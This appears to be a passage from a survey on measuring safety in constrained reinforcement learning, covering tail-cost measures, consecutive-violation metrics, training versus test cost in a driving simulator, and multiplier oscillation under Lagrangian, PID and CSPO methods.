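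A short period of very unsafe behavior can produce a high cumulative violation. On Humanoid Velocity, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 1,153, which exceeds the limit by 45 times the limit. An agent that behaved like PPO for 2.2% of training and was safe for the rest would have a cumulative violation of 1.0. P3O scored above 1.0 on this task, which could mean it was very unsafe for a short time or moderately unsafe for a long time.

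On every task where either method violated the constraint during training, the PID variant violated it less than PPO-Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues designed it to do this, but a table of final costs would not show the improvement. On Humanoid Velocity, the PID variant's final cost was actually higher, at 14.3 compared with 12.0 for PPO-Lagrangian.

FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods that stayed within the limit throughout training on Humanoid Velocity, but it did so because it barely learned to walk. It ended with a reward of 228, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 2,443.

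### What an average cost hides

All the measures so far that use a cost limit start from an episode's total cost, and most also average these totals over episodes. Both steps lose information, and averaging hides rare episodes with very high cost.

The *peak cost* is the highest cost of any single episode. It tends to rise with the number of episodes, so it is a fair comparison only between methods that ran the same number. A *tail quantile* is less sensitive to the number of episodes. For example, the 90% quantile is the cost that 90% of episodes do not exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of a chosen share of episodes with the highest costs, such as the worst 10%.

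In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) published an early table that shows how much the mean can leave out. In their version of Car Goal, an unsafe area lies near the goal, the robot starts at a random position, and each step in the unsafe area adds to the cost. They set the safety budget at about 20, the average cost of plain TRPO, which ignores safety. The costs below come from data collected during training.

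| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, ignoring cost | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Every method in the table meets the budget on average, including the one that ignores cost. Yet for each of the first four, about one episode in ten has a cost of around 50 or more, roughly two and a half times the budget. CPO and the two methods that put a Lagrange multiplier on the average cost have nearly the same 90% quantile as plain TRPO. PID-Lagrangian ranks best of the four by mean cost but worst by the 99% quantile.

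A safety constraint that applies only on average allows a policy to be less safe from some starting positions if it is safer from others. When Sootla and colleagues tested CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on balancing a double pendulum, both methods favored performance from some starting positions and safety from others. In Car Goal, a robot could similarly favor performance by driving straight through the unsafe area when it starts on the far side from the goal.

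Even the 99% quantile can miss rare episodes with high cost. Sauté TRPO has a 99% quantile of zero but a mean of 0.22, so at most 1% of its episodes had any cost, and the average cost of those episodes must have been at least about 22. That is slightly over the budget, so Sauté narrowly misses its aim.

CVaR can also reverse a ranking based on average cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the average cost of the worst half of test episodes alongside the average over all episodes. On Point Goal, CPO had a lower average cost than the off-policy method SAC-Lagrangian (42.6 against 57.1), but a slightly higher average cost in its worst half (85.2 against 83.0). Since 85.2 is exactly twice 42.6, the other half of CPO's episodes must have had zero cost. These figures come from ten test episodes for each of three training runs,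 so the difference between 85.2 and 83.0 could easily be chance.

### Runs of consecutive unsafe steps

The total cost of an episode doesn't show when the unsafe steps occurred. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard twenty times and a robot that stays in the middle of one for twenty steps both have a cost of 20. Eckel and colleagues argue that the second is worse, because a long violation is more harmful than a few brief ones and the agent learns less from it about where the boundary is. Whether the long violation is more harmful depends on the hazard. Twenty separate collisions are probably worse than one long scrape, but with overheating or radiation the long exposure is worse.

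Their measure is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. For a set D of episodes that the agent collects between updates,

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{MCC}_D\right],$$

where m_τ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode τ and l_τ is the length of the episode. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
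2. For each episode in it, find the longest run of unsafe steps and divide by the episode's length.
3. Keep the largest of these values in each batch of episodes.
4. Of the resulting values, keep only the highest share, which is 10% in the experiments on Safety-Gymnasium.
5. Average what remains.

If a batch has three 50-step episodes with longest runs of 8, 3 and 0, the values in step 2 are 0.16, 0.06 and 0, and the batch's value is 0.16. Dividing by episode length keeps a method from looking safe just because its episodes end early. For example, if a one-legged robot falls after 20 steps and was too fast for 16 of them in a row, the episode's cost is only 16, but its value is 0.8.

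On Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian had similar cost rates during training, 0.05 and 0.06. Over the three parts of training, however, EMCC was 0.34, 0.34 and 0.39 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.11, 0.07 and 0.10 for SAC-Lagrangian. In its worst episodes, TRPO-Lagrangian spent over a third of the episode in one continuous violation. Neither final policy met the cost limit, but TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of −1.6, compared with 25.7 for SAC-Lagrangian. This difference would fit the TRPO-Lagrangian robot getting stuck in a hazard while the SAC-Lagrangian robot drives across and continues.

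The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because step 3 takes the maximum over the batch, and the on-policy methods collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch while the off-policy methods collected only one. Suppose 5% of episodes have a run that lasts half the episode and the rest have none. With one episode per batch, 5% of batches have a value of 0.5, so the highest tenth averages 0.25. With ten episodes per batch, about 40% of batches contain such an episode, so the highest tenth averages 0.5, twice the score for the same behaviour. This could account for part of the gap on Point Goal, and it makes comparisons within each group more trustworthy than comparisons between the two.

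Changes over training within one method don't have this problem. On the Hopper velocity task, EMCC fell from 0.85 to 0.24 for TRPO-Lagrangian and rose from 0.61 to 0.97 for SAC-Lagrangian. Late in training, SAC-Lagrangian's worst episodes each had a single unbroken violation that lasted almost the whole episode.

An agent that disregards the constraint can also have a low EMCC. In one of Eckel and colleagues' test tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path straight through the forbidden region. Its runs were short, and it had the lowest EMCC of five methods in the later parts of training. But it also had the highest cost rate, and its final cost was 9.4, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

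### Training cost and test cost

An off-policy method needs two cost curves, one for data collection and one for tests, because it may explore with one policy and deploy another. Li and colleagues, who developed COX-Q, state that the cost limit should hold in both phases and that off-policy methods don't guarantee this.

ORAC and COX-Q both use optimistic exploration, in which the exploration policy shifts the learned policy's action towards actions that might turn out better than currently estimated. The *training cost* includes the effects of this shift, while the *test cost* comes from running the learned policy without it.

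COX-Q limits the shift in two ways. When the estimated future cost is above the limit, it moves the action only in directions that should both raise reward and lower cost. It also shortens the move if the full step would push the estimated cost over the limit. Both rules rely on the cost critic, so they offer little protection early in training, when the critic's estimates are poor. On the velocity tasks, COX-Q's training cost stayed near or below the limit while its test cost was close to zero, so either curve alone would be misleading about how much of the allowed cost the method uses.

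A curve of costs over training may come from separate evaluation episodes or from the training episodes themselves. CAPSULE runs ten extra evaluation episodes after each update, so its results show how dangerous each successive policy was but don't total the harm done while collecting data. CRAX logs costs from the training episodes once every million steps.

### The driving experiment

Li and colleagues' driving experiment is a useful test of the difference because they reported unsafe events in both phases. They used three scenarios in SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react to the agent. In Overtaking, the agent must pass a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway. In Intersection and T-junction, it must turn left without traffic lights and then change lanes.

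The agent chooses its acceleration and steering every quarter of a second. It earns reward for distance travelled, plus 30 for reaching the goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side brings a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. Leaving the planned route also brings a penalty of 10. If the agent has not reached the goal after 60 seconds, the episode counts as a timeout.

Li and colleagues first tried giving collisions a higher cost than milder offences, but the agent learned to drive off the road to avoid the larger penalty for crashing. If they had counted only collisions, this would have looked like an improvement, which is a good reason to report other unsafe events too.

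Each method was trained once per scenario for 512,000 steps, using the same random seed, and then tested on 2,000 episodes with random starting conditions. The training counts include collisions and driving off the road, but exclude the first 5,120 steps.

| Scenario | Measure | PID-Lagrangian PPO | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
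| | Test: off-road or wrong side | 99 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test: off-road or wrong side | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
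| | Test: off-road or wrong side | 94 | 26 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q has the fewest test collisions in Intersection and T-junction, and about as many as ORAC in Overtaking. CAL has the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. ORAC's safety differs most between training and testing. It has the second-fewest test collisions in Intersection and T-junction and the fewest in Overtaking, but roughly two to five times as many unsafe events during training as CAL.

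ORAC's timeouts also affect how to interpret its test result in Overtaking. Among the episodes that didn't time out, ORAC collided in 8.7%, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q.

The comparison between ORAC and COX-Q is the most informative in the table, because Li and colleagues gave both methods the same type of critic so that they would differ mainly in how they explore. During training, COX-Q had 48% fewer unsafe events than ORAC in Overtaking, 69% fewer in Intersection and 53% fewer in T-junction. CAL uses a different critic, so its lower training counts can't be attributed to exploration alone.

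Every method far exceeded the nominal cost limit of 0.01 per episode. At a cost of 10 per event, that limit allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes, or two in the whole test. COX-Q had 103 in Overtaking, 14 in Intersection and 21 in T-junction. Li and colleagues chose such a low limit to keep the agent permanently in the region where its exploration rules apply, so the experiment compares how far each method reduces harm and doesn't test whether it can satisfy a constraint. Overtaking is also partly unfair to all the methods, because other vehicles in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling. Cumulative violation would be an awkward measure here, because with a limit of 0.01, one collision in every 100 episodes already gives a value of 9.

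The training totals cover a fixed number of steps but an unknown number of episodes. A crash ends an episode and starts a new one, while a hesitant driver can use up 240 steps without attempting the manoeuvre. PID-Lagrangian PPO had an unsafe event about every 23 seconds of driving in T-junction, and CAL had one about every three minutes in Intersection.

Whether COX-Q or CAL causes fewer unsafe events overall depends on how long the trained policy stays in use. In Overtaking, COX-Q had 121 more unsafe events than CAL in training but 90 fewer in 2,000 test episodes, so it would make up the difference after about 2,700 trips. The same calculation gives about 16,000 trips for T-junction and 77,000 for Intersection. These estimates are very rough because there was only one training run per method.

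## How training stability is measured

Stability measures are meant to distinguish a training run that settles early from one that repeatedly exceeds the constraint limit until the end of training, even when both cause the same total harm.

Papers use "instability" for at least three things: cost that swings around the limit, a multiplier λ that swings, and reward that collapses after the method corrects a violation. These often occur together, but each needs its own measure.

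A reasonable way to measure the stability of cost is to report the largest violation after the run first meets the limit and the share of later epochs that exceed it. Suppose the limit is 25 and five epochs have average costs of 60, 20, 35, 15 and 30. The run first meets the limit in the second epoch. After that, its largest violation is 10, and two of the three remaining epochs exceed the limit.

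One measure of the multiplier's stability is the average size of its change between updates. Changes in the raw value of λ are hard to compare, because going from 50 to 60 affects training far less than going from 0 to 1. Stooke and colleagues instead plot u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the weight in a policy update that is placed on cost. It is 0 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. If λ alternates between 0.5 and 2 from one update to the next, the average change in u is 0.33.

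The simplest measure for reward is the return after recovery divided by the return before the violation. A method whose return drops from 20 to 12 keeps 60% of its return.

### Why a running sum overshoots

The usual update for λ adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising for as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. A toy system shows the effect:

$$\lambda(k+1) = \lambda(k) + 0.02\,\bigl(C(k) - 25\bigr), \qquad C(k+1) = C(k) - 10\,\bigl(\lambda(k) - 1\bigr).$$

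The first equation is the usual update for λ, with a cost limit of 25. The second is a crude model of how the policy's cost, C, responds to λ. When λ = 1, the reward and the cost penalty balance, so C stays constant. C rises when λ is below 1 and falls when λ is above 1. The system is in equilibrium only when C = 25 and λ = 1.

The table starts from C = 45 and λ = 0. Its last two columns come from a version that also reacts directly to the current violation.

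| Step | Cost, running sum only | λ | Cost, with direct reaction | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 0.00 | 45.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 55.0 | 0.40 | 45.0 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 1.00 | 41.0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 61.0 | 1.72 | 35.0 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 2.44 | 28.8 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 3.02 | 23.7 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 3.30 | 20.4 | 1.14 |

With the running sum alone, λ reaches its resting value of 1 at step 2, but the cost is then 61, so λ keeps growing. By the time the cost is under the limit of 25, λ is 3.30, and it falls only when the cost is below that limit. Getting back to 1 takes a total shortfall of 2.30/0.02 = 115 units. A cost can't be negative, so each step contributes at most 25 units, and the agent has to be much too cautious for at least five steps.

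The swings grow by a factor of √(1 + 0.02 × 10), or about 1.10, per step. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At 0.002, the factor is still 1.01. If neither cost nor λ can fall below zero, as is the case in practice, the swings stop growing but never die out. The cost stays at zero for six steps, then peaks at about 56 at step 20 and again at about 57 at step 36.

If λ(k) in the cost equation is replaced by λ(k) + 0.05(C(k) − 25), the weight on cost starts at 1.00 instead of 0 and begins to fall at step 4, while the cost is still over the limit. The swings shrink to about 0.84 times their previous size at each step. The cost bottoms out at 19.0, and its next peak is 26.8. But if 0.05 becomes 0.25, the system overcorrects at every step, and the swings grow by a factor of about 1.42.

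Stooke and colleagues derived the same effect for a general problem with parameters x and a constraint g(x) = 0. In continuous time, training behaves like a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot{x} + \bigl(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g = 0.$$

The last term pulls x back towards the constraint with strength α, which comes from the step size of λ. The matrix A comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and acts as friction if it is positive definite. The direct reaction, with strength β, can only add friction. The toy system has no friction of its own, so it is a pessimistic model of the plain update, which may well settle on a real task.

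### The PID Lagrangian method

Engineers have long used PID controllers to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. Stooke and colleagues applied the same idea to λ. At update k, with measured cost C_k and limit d, their method computes

$$\Delta_k = C_k - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\; C_k - C_{k-1}),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr).$$

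The *proportional* term, K_PΔ_k, is the direct reaction in the toy system. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below.

The *integral* term, K_I I_k, is the old running sum. The method still needs it because a task may require a positive λ to keep the cost at the limit, where the proportional term is zero.

The *derivative* term, K_D∂_k, raises λ while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit. It is zero when the cost is decreasing, so it does not slow the decrease.

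In an example with a cost limit of 25, K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0.03, the running sum is 20 when the cost rises from 30 to 40. The excess of 15 raises the sum to 35. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are then 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, 0.02 × 35 = 0.70 and 0.03 × 10 = 0.30, so λ is 1.75. If the cost then drops to 20, the terms become −0.25, 0.60 and 0, and λ falls to 0.35. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60.

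If the drop to 20 was only noise, such a quick response makes λ jump for no reason. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the inputs to the proportional and derivative terms. They also divided the whole policy objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't produce an oversized update.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" compares the running sum with and without a proportional term on Safety Gym. The tests on Doggo Goal, at the second constrained level and with a cost limit of 50, covered a wide range of values for K_I, the weight on the running sum. With the running sum alone, the cost oscillated at low K_I. Raising K_I reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but it also lowered the return. Adding a proportional term with a weight K_P of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high until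 K_I reached about 0.1. A derivative term, tested on Doggo Button, removed the remaining overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly.

The three kinds of instability need separate measures because judging by the cost curve alone can lead to the wrong setting, as one of these experiments shows. On Doggo Button with a limit of 200, the running sum with a high K_I of 0.1 gave a smooth cost curve, but λ jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the return was lower in the long run. The agent was in effect alternating between learning only about reward and learning only about cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ was fairly steady, most of the cost oscillation was gone and the return stayed high.

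Controller settings also depend on the scale of the reward, since a task with larger rewards needs a larger multiplier λ. Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. On Point Goal, the learning curves were then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without such a correction, multiplier swings may differ between two tasks only because the tasks use different units.

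### Largest violations and cost distributions

Ji and colleagues measured oscillation by pooling training episodes from 40 navigation and six velocity tasks and sorting them by cost into classes from Strongly Unsafe to Strongly Safe. PPO-Lagrangian had more episodes in both extreme classes than CPO, whose costs were more concentrated around the limit. The PID variant had fewer Strongly Unsafe episodes than PPO-Lagrangian and a larger share of Safe ones, with similar rewards during training.

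The shares are easy to read and, unlike violation frequency, they count large swings in both directions. But they discard the order of the episodes, so a run that oscillates between safe and unsafe throughout has the same distribution as one that is unsafe for its first half and safe for its second.

The distribution is also a poor guide to the final result, because a method can evidently reduce the worst episodes during training and still finish above the cost limit more often. In Ji and colleagues' results for 20 navigation tasks, the PID variant exceeds the limit in 11 and PPO-Lagrangian in six. On Car Goal, the PID variant's cost is 2.47 times the limit, and it gets almost no reward.

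OmniSafe's *Case Study* measures the largest violation of the cost limit and the distribution of costs relative to that limit. It covers four tasks, with ten million training steps and five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian does worse on both measures. The PID variant and Sauté have much smaller largest violations. CUP, which improves reward first and then projects the policy back towards the limit, keeps more of its costs below the limit.

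These plots leave out every data point more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is a strange choice for a measure of extremes. If a run's episodic costs have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, the filter removes any episode with a cost above 85, which is the kind of episode the largest violation is meant to measure. The filter also favours erratic methods, because a larger standard deviation moves the cutoff further from the mean. The comparison of distributions is more trustworthy, since a few missing points hardly change it.

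The case study also describes P3O as oscillating less than PPO-Lagrangian but earning slightly less reward. In CRAX, P3O had the largest cumulative violation on most tasks, with a penalty coefficient that starts at 0.01. Belouadah and colleagues, who ran P3O in OmniSafe, list a penalty factor of 20, so different settings may explain why the two results differ.

### CSPO and the speed of recovery

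Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah and colleagues, adds a direct reaction to violations, as the PID method does, but adjusts the strength of that reaction according to how sharply the cost changes with the policy.

Let θ be the parameters of the policy and g(θ) its estimated cost minus the limit. The gradient ∇g gives the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and its length ‖∇g‖ gives the steepness. For small changes, the shortest step that removes a fraction α of a violation has length

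$$\alpha\,\frac{g(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla g(\theta)\rVert}.$$

With α = 1 and a violation of 5, this is 0.5 if the steepness is 10 and 5 if the steepness is 1. A correction of fixed strength would overshoot in the first case or take too long in the second. CSPO builds the adjustment into the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,g(\theta))}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

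where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For a violation of 5 and α = 0.3, the extra weight is about 0.015 at a steepness of 10 and 1.5 at a steepness of 1. Within the limit it is zero, so the correction doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. Belouadah and colleagues also clip and average the scaling factor over time, because gradient estimates are noisy.

To measure recovery, they define two quantities for each violation:

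$$\text{TTS} = e - s, \qquad \text{RP} = \frac{J_{\text{after}}}{J_{\text{before}}}.$$

*Time to safety* (TTS) is the number of epochs from when the average cost first exceeds the limit to when it falls back within the limit. *Reward preservation* (RP) is the average return after the recovery divided by the return before the violation.

The invented run from the first section had costs of 60, 80, 55, 20, 10, 35, 15, 30, 20 and 28, with a limit of 25. Its first violation has a time to safety of 3, and the next two have 1 each. The last violation begins in the final epoch and the run stops before it ends, so the formula gives it no value. If researchers leave out unfinished violations, a method that stays above the limit can look better than it is.

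Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on four navigation and five velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and a limit of 25. Each cell below has the mean time to safety in epochs, followed by the number of violations. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to the usual Lagrangian method.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.1 / 66 | 4.1 / 116 | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 |
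| Point Button | 3.7 / 104 | 5.2 / 145 | 5.1 / 83 | 5.0 / 125 |
| Car Goal | 4.2 / 117 | 4.4 / 135 | 7.2 / 141 | 6.1 / 148 |
| Car Button | 4.5 / 116 | 5.0 / 142 | 11.8 / 214 | 12.3 / 108 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 4.6 / 139 | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 / 101 | 4.2 / 135 | 9.7 / 140 | 6.5 / 124 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 40 | 3.2 / 84 | 26.3 / 110 | 9.3 / 118 |
| Hopper | 2.3 / 13 | 3.0 / 129 | 20.7 / 83 | 9.5 / 114 |
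| Swimmer | 4.4 / 20 | 5.2 / 25 | 8.7 / 28 | 12.8 / 116 |

CSPO recovers fastest on six tasks and APPO on the other three. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, CSPO is faster everywhere, usually by a wide margin.

The results for the number of violations are more mixed. This number almost certainly counts epochs over the limit, not separate excursions, because training lasted 500 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian's 112 violations on Point Goal, at 7.1 epochs each, would otherwise have taken nearly 800. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian were over the limit for about the same number of epochs, but CSPO's excursions were much shorter, so it must have crossed the limit more often, roughly 24 times compared with nine. CSPO therefore oscillated more in the usual sense, though with smaller consequences if short excursions are also mild.

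The PID variant recovers faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, but has more violations on seven. So a short time to safety doesn't mean a method is safe more of the time. Neither measure includes the size of a violation.

Reward preservation was less informative. On Point Goal, Car Goal, Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, every method scores between 0.97 and 1.06. Most of these methods spend the later part of training near the limit, where a correction is small and reduces reward only slightly. PPO-Lagrangian has the clearest losses, scoring about 0.82 on Hopper and 0.81 on Swimmer. On Point Button, CSPO scores slightly lower than PPO-Lagrangian, 0.96 compared with 0.98.

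The ratio is also misleading when returns are close to zero or negative. On Car Button, the PID variant's final return is about −1.4, so its ratio of 0.83 does not necessarily mean that it lost 17% of its return. A return that improves from −1.2 to −1.0 gives the same ratio. On Swimmer, CSPO's ratio has a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.99 across seeds, so the mean is almost uninformative. A difference in return, divided by a fixed reference such as the best final return on the task, would be easier to interpret.

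Belouadah and colleagues then looked at where CSPO is slow. They measured the steepness ‖∇g‖ at each violation and compared the flattest 30% with the steepest 30%:

| Task | TTS, flat | TTS, steep | RP, flat | RP, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 | 5.25 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 2.33 | 6.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 | 7.45 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Recovery takes 1.4 to 2.6 times as long where the constraint is steep. Belouadah and colleagues see this as intended, because CSPO is more cautious there to avoid overshooting and to preserve reward. The benefit to reward is hard to see in the results, since reward preservation is slightly lower in the steep cases.

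CSPO's formulas suggest another reason. Its correction removes roughly the same fraction of a violation however steep the constraint is. But a step that improves reward can raise the cost more where the constraint is steep, so the correction has more to offset. Violations may also simply be larger there. The comparison includes only CSPO, so it can't show whether a method without the scaling would have overshot. A direct test would be to run CSPO with a constant scaling factor and split its violations in the same way.

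On Point Goal, a larger α reduced cost faster but temporarily lowered the return. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for velocity tasks. They also tried setting α in proportion to the violation, which controlled cost about as well but did not consistently increase reward.

### How much depends on the multiplier

Swings in the multiplier λ matter less if many values of λ give a good policy. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the range of good values in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with λ fixed for the whole run, using 25 values of λ on each of four Point tasks, with ten seeds. They plotted the final return and cost against λ and called the plot a *λ-profile*. The best fixed value, λ*, is where the cost curve crosses the limit of 25.

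The profiles were steep. Below λ* the policy breaks the limit, and above it the return drops, so only values close to λ* give a safe policy with a high return. λ* also varied between tasks with no obvious pattern. It rose from Circle to Goal to Button, which Spoor and colleagues rank in order of increasing difficulty, then dropped for Push, which they consider the hardest. Part of this variation may only reflect differences in reward scale, which they didn't correct for.

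They then compared the best fixed value, λ*, with the usual automatic update. The automatic update reached the same return and cost as λ* on Circle and Goal, and a higher return on Button and Push, though the advantage on Push is less certain because training there had not fully converged. The higher return is surprising because, in theory, the automatic update should converge to λ*. The training curves suggest that the automatic update can do better because λ starts close to zero, so the agent first learns to earn reward and then corrects its cost. With λ fixed at λ*, the agent is cautious from the beginning and improves more gradually.

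These results suggest that oscillation may also be useful, at least in a simulator. The phase when λ is too low causes most of the early harm, but the agent may need that phase to learn the task at all.

Spoor and colleagues also used six seeds to compare the automatic update with a PID version that had no derivative term. For the period after each run first reached the limit, they measured the share of time steps over the limit and the best return achieved within it.

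| Task | Usual update: best return | Over the limit | PID version: best return | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never reached the limit | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The PID version had a visibly smoother multiplier on all four tasks, but it reduced violations on only two. A multiplier can be steady but too low to prevent violations. On Goal, the PID version never got within the limit, so the measure is undefined for what is clearly the worst result in the table.

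Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a plug-and-play solution. That seems right, but their comparison is a weak test of the PID method. They used a step size of 0.035 for the usual update and a K_I of 0.0001, which is 350 times smaller. The multiplier may have been smooth mainly because it changed slowly, which would also fit the failure on Goal. Their K_P was also 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1. The two studies used different code, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but a proportional term that small is unlikely to provide much damping.

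Other sources also describe results as sensitive to the initial value and learning rate of λ. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, high values of either can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to violations. Belouadah and colleagues varied both settings and found that PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to them than CSPO. Even CSPO used too little of its safety budget when λ started at 0.1.

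### Other ways to damp the swings

In *augmented Lagrangian* methods such as APPO, the quadratic penalty takes effect once the cost comes within λ/ρ of the limit, where ρ is the penalty's strength. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, it starts 5 units below the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, APPO recovered within about three to five epochs on all nine tasks, which makes it the most consistent method by that measure, but it had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian on four of them.

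*Active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC) goes further than PID control in two ways. It estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than λ, such as noise and the policy's own learning, and corrects for that. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. If the cost is initially steady at 65, the limit is 25, and the speed parameter is 0.1 per update, the target is 54.4 after 10 updates, 33.0 after 30 and 26.6 after 50.

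The moving target avoids the sudden rise in λ that causes overshoot. But with this target, a cost of 50 after 10 updates counts as better than required, although it is twice the limit. A fair evaluation therefore has to measure violations against the real limit and include early training.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These are maximums, not typical results. The 67% reduction is also not clearly a success. If the old method's average cost was 25, exactly at the limit, the new one's would be about 8, leaving two thirds of the budget unused. The paper proves that ADRC estimates disturbances more accurately than a running sum does if one of ADRC's settings is above a bound. That bound depends on how strongly the disturbances react to the cost, which nobody knows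 in advance for a neural network policy.

A third idea is to learn a separate multiplier λ for each state, so that the agent can be more careful near hazards than elsewhere. Feasible Actor-Critic does this with a neural network that outputs λ. The evidence on its stability is unfavourable. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) varied the learning rate of λ for an ordinary off-policy Lagrangian method on a speed-limit task and for Feasible Actor-Critic on simulated driving. Oscillations in λ changed the learning curves of both methods, especially Feasible Actor-Critic. A network can oscillate in many more ways than a single multiplier, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two methods ran on different tasks.

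### When a smooth curve hides a useless policy

A robot that never moves would score as the most stable agent on most of the measures in this section, because it would have no violations to recover from.

On the first constrained level of Doggo Goal, Ji and colleagues report zero cost for the PID variant and for PCPO, a relative of CPO that projects each update back towards the limit. Both also earned zero reward, to two decimal places, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. The task was achievable, since CPO earned 30% of PPO's reward at half the cost limit. Ranking the methods by cost alone would still place the two idle policies above CPO.

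The opposite failure, a low return despite using most of the allowed cost, is harder to notice. In Belouadah and colleagues' results for Point Goal and Car Goal, the PID variant ends with a cost close to the limit and a return less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's. Caution doesn't explain the low return, because a cautious policy would keep its cost well below the limit.

Unused budget can be a sign of excessive caution, but it doesn't prove it. On the Hopper velocity task, CSPO has a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian (7.1 versus 22.6) but a higher return (1,692 versus 607).

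Methods that stabilize training can deliberately give up some reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most methods failed to stay consistently safe because they oscillated near the constraint limit. Its own method, IP3O, complied best on a set of ball and car tasks but earned slightly less reward. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on its size, so a stability result should include the return measured over the same part of training.

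## How the error of a cost critic is measured, and why it tends to run low

In the invented ten-epoch run from the first section, the critic predicted a discounted cost of 1.4 for the final policy, but the cost in the test episodes was 2.2. To find such an error, researchers have to compare the critic's predictions with the costs that follow.

### The rollout test

The usual test has five steps:

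1. Pause training and freeze the policy. The critic predicts cost under the current policy, so the right answer changes with every update.
2. Choose some states and record the critic's prediction for each.
3. Run many episodes from those states with the frozen policy.
4. Discount the costs that follow each state, using the critic's own γ, and average the totals over the episodes.
5. Subtract this average from the prediction. Repeat the test at intervals and plot the difference over training.

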